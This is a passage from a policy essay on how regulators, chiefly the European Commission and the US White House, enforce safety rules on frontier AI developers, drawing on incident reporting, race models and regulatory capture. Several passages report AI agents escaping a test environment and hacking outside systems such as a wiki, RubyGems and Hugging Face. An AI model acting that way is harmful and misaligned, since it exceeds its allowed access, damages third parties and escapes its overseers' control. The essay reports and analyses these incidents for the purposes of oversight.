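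The Commission couldn't fine either company at that point, so this is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that friendly contact leads companies to report. The official didn't say how far in advance the companies had called, and a company gives up very little by telling a regulator what it will publish the next day.

The incidents that OpenAI hadn't announced are more revealing. On September 5, OpenAI publicly confirmed its agents' takeover of the German-language wiki, which had begun by May. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't say when, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). On September 11, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. The cooperative year worked better than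 outsiders can see if OpenAI told the Commission about these cases in the spring, but it failed where cooperation was most needed if OpenAI waited until researchers were about to publish.

OpenAI may not have missed a deadline even if it waited to report the incident. The code gives signatories 5 days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. As The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out, nobody stole anything from the wiki or showed measurable harm, so neither deadline clearly applied. California's law has a similar gap for near misses.

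Regnier was blunter about the companies on September 11. He said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. He also said officials were in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission was disapproving openly, staying in contact and keeping a severe sanction in reserve, which is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. However, criticism of two companies' management in general can stigmatize more easily than criticism of a particular mistake.

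A recall would be hard to carry out because European businesses have built products on these models. Cornelißen writes that one is unlikely but no longer unthinkable. According to Help Net Security, the new powers could worsen an already tense relationship between the Commission and American developers. The threat of a recall will be more believable if the Commission first shows that it is willing to use less severe measures.

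### Whether the Act covers an escape from a test

By October, the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office had judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed that requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models, without naming any. One of the questions was whether the models run in environments they can't escape from.

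Officials asked politely, found the answer inadequate and escalated, as they should under responsive regulation. The episode also gives some support to adversarial enforcement, since a year of friendly relations hadn't persuaded either company to hand over everything the regulator wanted. But the companies may have misjudged what officials needed, or their lawyers may have preferred to wait for a formal request, which gives them a legal basis for sharing confidential material.

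The investigation could still fail on a point of law. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the breach outside the Act's reporting duty. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal one it never released.

One reply is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and attacks real systems. Another is that the other model involved was OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. If it was already on sale in Europe, the Commission can argue that OpenAI had to manage its risks wherever it was running. Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe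 ready for rogue AI?* (2026), while some lawmakers and lawyers are asking whether the law needs changing.

If the companies' reading prevails, Europe's sanctions won't apply at the stage when the most serious known failures happened. A recall wouldn't help directly either, because the developer could withdraw the model from Europe and keep running it internally in California. It would work only by threatening the company's European sales until it improved its testing.

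### Thirty-six people

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the end of July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* quotes Virkkunen's earlier reply to a member of the European Parliament, which said the office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The counts of 36 and more than 40 may differ in date or in whom they include. Fortune reports that the office was also adding 38 people, though Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes earlier difficulty in recruiting.

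The AI Office has about one safety specialist for each company it wrote to in August, which is a reasonable ratio by the standards of older regulators. American workplace inspectors once had more than 1,500 sites each. But examining an AI developer takes much longer than inspecting a workplace. INPO uses about 20 people for five or six weeks to evaluate one nuclear site. At that rate, 40 people could examine six frontier developers in about four months if they did nothing else. Unlike a reactor, which changes little in that time, a developer may release several new models.

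Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, including members of its 60-person scientific panel. It must consider whether they had contracts with any model provider in the previous 12 months, which protects their independence but excludes some of the people who know the models best.

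So far, the EU has depended on developers inviting it to test their models. By September 10 its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) put the delay for Anthropic's model at three months. An evaluation that starts that late can find a danger only after the public has been exposed to it. The Commission can now set a deadline for access, but it needs enough staff to use that access.

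### What would show that it works

By early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had fined a frontier developer, ordered one to take corrective action or forced one to open a model for testing. Its scientific panel had held a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping control, according to a Commission page, and met in person for the first time on November 23. The AI Office was seeking advice on "embedded" evaluations of the riskiest models, a term that suggests evaluators working inside the companies. Such evaluators could build the ties with developers that reintegrative enforcement depends on.

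Reporting dates would be a more useful measure than fines, which are not to be expected after only four months and wouldn't prove success even if there were many. For each incident, the Commission could publish when the company discovered it, when it told the AI Office, and whether an outsider already knew, without naming the model. If the approach works, companies should increasingly be the first to report, even in cases like the wiki that they could have hoped to keep quiet.

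The Commission could also check companies' honesty by independently repeating their work, as researchers did to check the ratings of Australian nursing home inspectors. Its evaluators could choose a few safety tests at random from a developer's documents, run them on the same version of the model and compare the results. A developer that expected such checks would have less reason to skip a test or describe it vaguely.

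Another sign would be that the Commission treats developers according to how they behave. If OpenAI and Anthropic answer fully and repair what went wrong, the Commission should close their cases and say so publicly. If either gives evasive answers, the Commission should begin an evaluation and then issue an order, even if the company has signed the code. Meta should be able to satisfy officials without signing it, and other developers will learn more from seeing that happen than from another warning about recalls.

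## How far the older evidence carries over to AI developers

Regulators can copy the tools of older agencies, as the European Commission has, but they can't assume the tools will work the same way. Frontier AI developers differ from nursing homes, factories and airlines in at least six ways, and the differences don't all favor the same enforcement style.

### A handful of very rich companies

An official who oversees six developers can get to know the safety staff at each, which no American workplace inspector could do. In the Australian nursing homes, respectful confrontation worked best when the inspector already knew the director. The small number of firms therefore favors reintegrative enforcement, and it also makes close supervision affordable. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to make developers get approval before they release a model, assumes that the high cost of training will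 keep the number of models to review small.

The companies' wealth is a problem for both styles of enforcement. A developer that earns billions of dollars a month can ignore a fine that would close a nursing home, and it can pay lawyers for as long as a case lasts. Either kind of regulator therefore needs penalties that grow with a company's sales, or the power to stop a product.

### A race that rewards cheating

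A developer that skips a test may launch ahead of its rivals and keep the customers it wins. In the enforcement game, tripling the gain from cheating raises the share of evasions a regulator has to catch from 25 percent to 75 percent. Executives who sincerely regret one lapse will face the same temptation at the next launch. Competition between developers is therefore a reason for adversarial enforcement, or at least for heavier penalties than nursing homes needed.

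*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models this temptation as a race between two teams for a large prize. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost time and money, or skips them and moves faster. A team that skips them may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains.

Suppose skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast and carries a 50 percent risk of disaster. If the prize is large enough to outweigh all other costs, the average payoffs are roughly these, counting what each of two safe teams would get as 1:

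| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Team takes precautions | 1 | 0 |
| Team skips them | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Each team does better by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither skipped them. Unsafe development spreads because teams in the model copy whoever is doing well. At this speed, this conflict between individual and group interests arises when the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, safe development spreads without any incentive. Below it, the teams gain more as a group by taking the risk.

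The researchers then let safe teams give up some of their own speed to slow down an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one. In the middle range, punishment worked at least as well as rewards, except where rewards slowed the giver a lot but sped up the recipient even more. At low risk, punishment that slowed the punisher a little and the rival a lot also suppressed risk-taking that benefited both teams, while rewards did not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that punishment may work better once regulators know the danger is high.

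In this model, playing tit for tat, which means starting out safe and then copying the rival's last move, did nothing to spread safe behavior, probably because one team wins before retaliation can matter. Taking away an unsafe team's earnings for the round in which it was caught also made little difference, because the outcome depended on speed. A regulator in a real race might therefore achieve more by delaying a launch than by imposing a fine.

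The model's warning about over-regulation is less convincing because, in the model, a disaster ruins only the reckless team. A 30 percent risk can look acceptable if nobody counts the harm to the public. Punishment in the model also comes from rivals, who always know what the other team did.

Voluntary pledges help in the same model if someone enforces them. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) let teams choose whether to pledge to be safe, and punished only those that pledged and then cheated. Unsafe behavior fell in the middle range, and teams could still take risks when the danger was low. But part of the pressure to pledge came from safe teams that dropped their own precautions whenever a rival refused, which would be alarming in a real safety agreement. When punishment was weak, some teams pledged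 and cheated anyway. The White House accord has no penalties, so it would do badly in this model.

### Newer models of the race

Persuading companies one at a time may not slow a race much. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that compete for a prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. If one company slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls 27 percent as much as it would under a rule binding all three. A reintegrative regulator would need commitments from all the companies and a way to show each one that the others were keeping theirs.

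Gan also applies the model to the White House accord, which calls for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. If the audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, and the companies would cancel part of the benefit by racing faster. If there were also a common limit on speed, the chance would fall to 4 percent. The 75 percent starting point is an assumption borrowed from a scenario, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

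Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the risk of disaster is low, they always race. If it is very high, they can hold back even when neither can see the other's unreleased work. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if each company would find out soon enough if the other cheated. For example, if safety research advances at half the companies' top speed and a company can hide its progress for six months, it can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay, which supports the AI Office's interest in "embedded" evaluations.

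Other recent work looks at customers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on an AI model pay more for a safer one because accidents cost them money, and competition among these businesses generally raises spending on safety. Subsidies raise that spending further, at the public's expense. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who decide how often to monitor a developer, and finds that stronger punishment for unsafe behavior makes safe development more attractive in the long run.

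None of these models includes a manager deciding whether to confess or an official whose manner might affect that decision. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* assumes perfect enforcement, and *Trust or Check?* leaves out regulators' own motives. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as a question for future research. The models can help a regulator choose between fines, delays and disclosure, but they can't show whether officials should treat a firm that broke the rules as redeemable or as an opponent.

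### Officials who know less than the firms

An adversarial regulator has to prove that a company broke a rule, which is easier when the rule is specific. But officials can't write good specific rules for a technology they don't understand well. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with broad principles, watching closely how companies apply them, and adding specific rules as officials learn more. They assume that regulators can judge whether a company's practices are adequate before they can say exactly what those practices should be.

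Regulating by broad principles favors reintegrative enforcement at first, because officials and engineers must work out together what a principle such as "test for dangerous abilities" requires. But officials who rely on a company to explain its technology are easy to mislead, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. They need a way to check what they are told. Litigation becomes more practical as the rules become more specific.

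### Models that change within months

An Australian nursing home was usually much the same when inspectors returned two years later, but a developer may replace an AI model several times before a court decides a case about it. This fast turnover favors a regulator that contacts the developer the day it learns of a problem.

Frequent releases could make cooperation easier, because a company would face the consequences of its conduct sooner. If a company values a dollar next year at 80 cents, it values a dollar in three months at about 95 cents. With the payoffs in the enforcement game, a regulator that checks every quarter would have to catch only about 6 percent of evasions, compared with 25 percent if it checks every year. But it would have to catch them within the quarter, which an agency with a few dozen technical staff may not manage. A slow lawsuit is still useful when it concerns how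 executives make decisions, since their habits can outlast any one model.

### Harm that nobody can undo

In 1937, an American company sold a liquid antibiotic after testing its flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The drug contained a chemical used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining 234 gallons. *Certified Safe* recounts the episode because it led Congress to require evidence of safety before a drug goes on sale. Inspectors could not recover an AI model in the same way once thousands of people had copied it.

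Fines also deter less when the possible harm is enormous, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion risks causing $10 trillion in damage, it would pay at most a tenth of that. For irreversible harm, this favors compulsory checks before release over punishment afterward.

Under *Certified Safe*, a developer would need permission to train a very large AI model. During training, the developer and officials would agree on safety requirements and on experiments to show that the model met them. The developer could release the model only after it passed. Officials could run this process courteously and let a company that failed try again, so it's compatible with reintegrative enforcement. But the proposal follows the FAA's procedure for certifying aircraft, and Boeing employees misled the FAA during that procedure. *Certified Safe* also lists internal use of an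 unapproved model as a challenge, and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased model.

### Employees who want more caution

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development. Fudenberg and Koh cite it as a sign of growing support for restraint. Braithwaite's theory works only when people agree that the act was wrong, and many people at these companies would probably agree that skipping a safety test is wrong. An official who condemned the skipped test could strengthen these employees' position in the next argument about a launch date, but condemning the whole company might push them into defending it.

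This difference favors reintegrative enforcement, but it also helps adversarial regulators, because worried employees make good witnesses. Neither kind of regulator can count on employees to speak up, though. Signing a statement with a thousand colleagues is much safer than reporting one's own manager, and an employee who owns shares in the company may lose money by doing so.

### Safe harbors and confidential reports

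Before any of the current laws took effect, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed ways to encourage such reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers report test results, dangerous abilities, incidents and near misses to government, one another and outside experts. Commercially sensitive details about how a company built its AI model would go only to government. Companies would receive their rivals' safety information only if they contributed their own. They might also pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they took part in good faith.

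The proposal included a safe harbor from legal liability, modeled on those in environmental and financial regulation, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Kolt and colleagues also warned that a duty to disclose test results might lead some companies to test less thoroughly.

Governments have adopted reporting duties more readily than protections for companies that report. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report some test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California and the EU now require reports of some incidents, but neither guarantees a lower penalty to a company that reports its own violation.

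Whistleblowers have fared somewhat better. *Certified Safe* called for stronger federal protection for employees in the industry. California has since protected some safety staff from retaliation, and the AI Office has opened its confidential channel.

Removing names, as NASA does with pilots' reports, would work less well for AI developers. Kolt and colleagues note that readers may be able to guess the developer from the tests it ran, and guessing is easy when there are only six or so candidates. They suggest letting government see the names but hiding them from rivals. A body like NASA could still collect the reports, but it would have to alert someone immediately if an AI model was still dangerous.

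A safe harbor for AI would also have to address product delays. A lower fine won't persuade a company to report a violation if the regulator then blocks its product for a month while rivals keep selling theirs. Regulators can apply Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning about fines to delays. If a company that hides a violation has a 10 percent chance of being caught and would then face a 20-week block, its expected delay is two weeks. A company that comes forward should face a block of no more than two weeks, unless the danger requires a longer one.

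### Influence and capture

Large AI companies have had unusual access to the officials who oversee them. In August 2026, the White House showed a group of companies its framework for reviewing new AI models but decided not to publish it. According to the AI Now Institute, the group included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked for the framework's release. They argued that secrecy helps the biggest developers, because smaller and open-source companies were largely left out of the meetings.

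An innocent explanation for part of this is that open-source developers may have had less need to see the framework because, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models. But a small company with a closed model could still reach the threshold without knowing what officials would ask for.

Companies have also influenced the rules through drafting, donations and expertise. Their leaders drafted the principles of the White House accord, and people who run or invest in AI companies gave large sums to a committee that supports the president. Kolt did the work on responsible reporting at Google DeepMind, which also employed two co-authors. These ties don't make the proposal bad, and officials need such expertise, but a regulator that gets most of its ideas from the industry may overlook measures the industry dislikes.

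Access and donations give companies a chance to capture a regulator, but they don't prove capture. A decision that helped a company and that officials couldn't justify on safety grounds would be stronger evidence. Events in 2026 also showed that the industry's influence was limited. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by June, technology companies that had bet heavily on Trump's early hands-off approach were reeling from his administration's plan to vet AI models, and that some missed the kind of regulation Biden had favored.

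### Releases held up on unstated criteria

Officials with broad discretion can also punish companies for political reasons. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of a Commerce Department directive that *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes as rare. Citing security concerns, the administration then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approved access customer by customer (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model".

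By July, the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. In September, the administration asked both developers to withhold models from British testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

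The framework finalized in August was supposed to make reviews more orderly. It gives the government 30 days to examine an AI model that has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks, but Axios reports that it doesn't clearly define either condition. The underlying executive order says the framework isn't a mandatory license, according to Fortune (2026), but the Center for American Progress, a liberal advocacy group, calls the system "de facto" licensing and warns that Trump could use it to retaliate against enemies.

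These cases don't show favoritism. Powerful hacking tools are a plausible reason for caution, and OpenAI faced restrictions even though Greg Brockman, one of its leaders, was a major donor. But Anthropic had to withdraw models already in use, while OpenAI only had to limit a coming release. The difference could reflect timing, the dangers of the models or favoritism. Without knowing the criteria, outsiders can't tell which, and a company can't know what to do differently next time.

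### Which style is more exposed

Reintegrative enforcement is more exposed to capture because it depends on private meetings, long relationships and an official's judgment that a company has reformed. An official who is too friendly can excuse almost anything, as happened with Southwest Airlines. Adversarial enforcement is more exposed to selective punishment, because when several companies have had similar incidents, an official can sue only the one that criticized the government. The lawsuit will hurt that company even if it wins.

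However, a lawsuit requires a public complaint, evidence and a judge. The White House restricted access to AI models through requests and a directive, mostly without publicly explaining its standards. Informal enforcement can therefore hide political punishment as easily as favors, especially when a company depends on the government's goodwill and doesn't feel free to refuse a "voluntary" request.

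### Safeguards

Published criteria would make it harder for a friendly official to let a dangerous model through or for a hostile one to single out a critic. The government could announce that it will review any AI model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test, while keeping the test questions secret. It could then give the company written reasons for any delay and let a court review them quickly.

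Outsiders also need to see some of the results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal unit that tests AI models, used to publish reports on its reviews. The administration told it to pause them, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Gizmodo. Publishing the results after a few months, without details that would help an attacker, would let researchers check whether officials had treated similar models alike. Experts with security clearance could see the rest, which would give Ayres and Braithwaite's third party a role without making dangerous information public.

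Having several enforcers also protects against capture, because a state attorney general or the European Commission can act when federal officials won't. But each additional enforcer might choose targets for political reasons, so each needs its own published criteria.

Deadlines are harder to get right. If officials had to approve an AI model or object in writing within 30 days, they couldn't quietly hold it up for months. But the 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States. An AI regulator could start with a short deadline and extend it if officials state in writing which danger they still need to test for.
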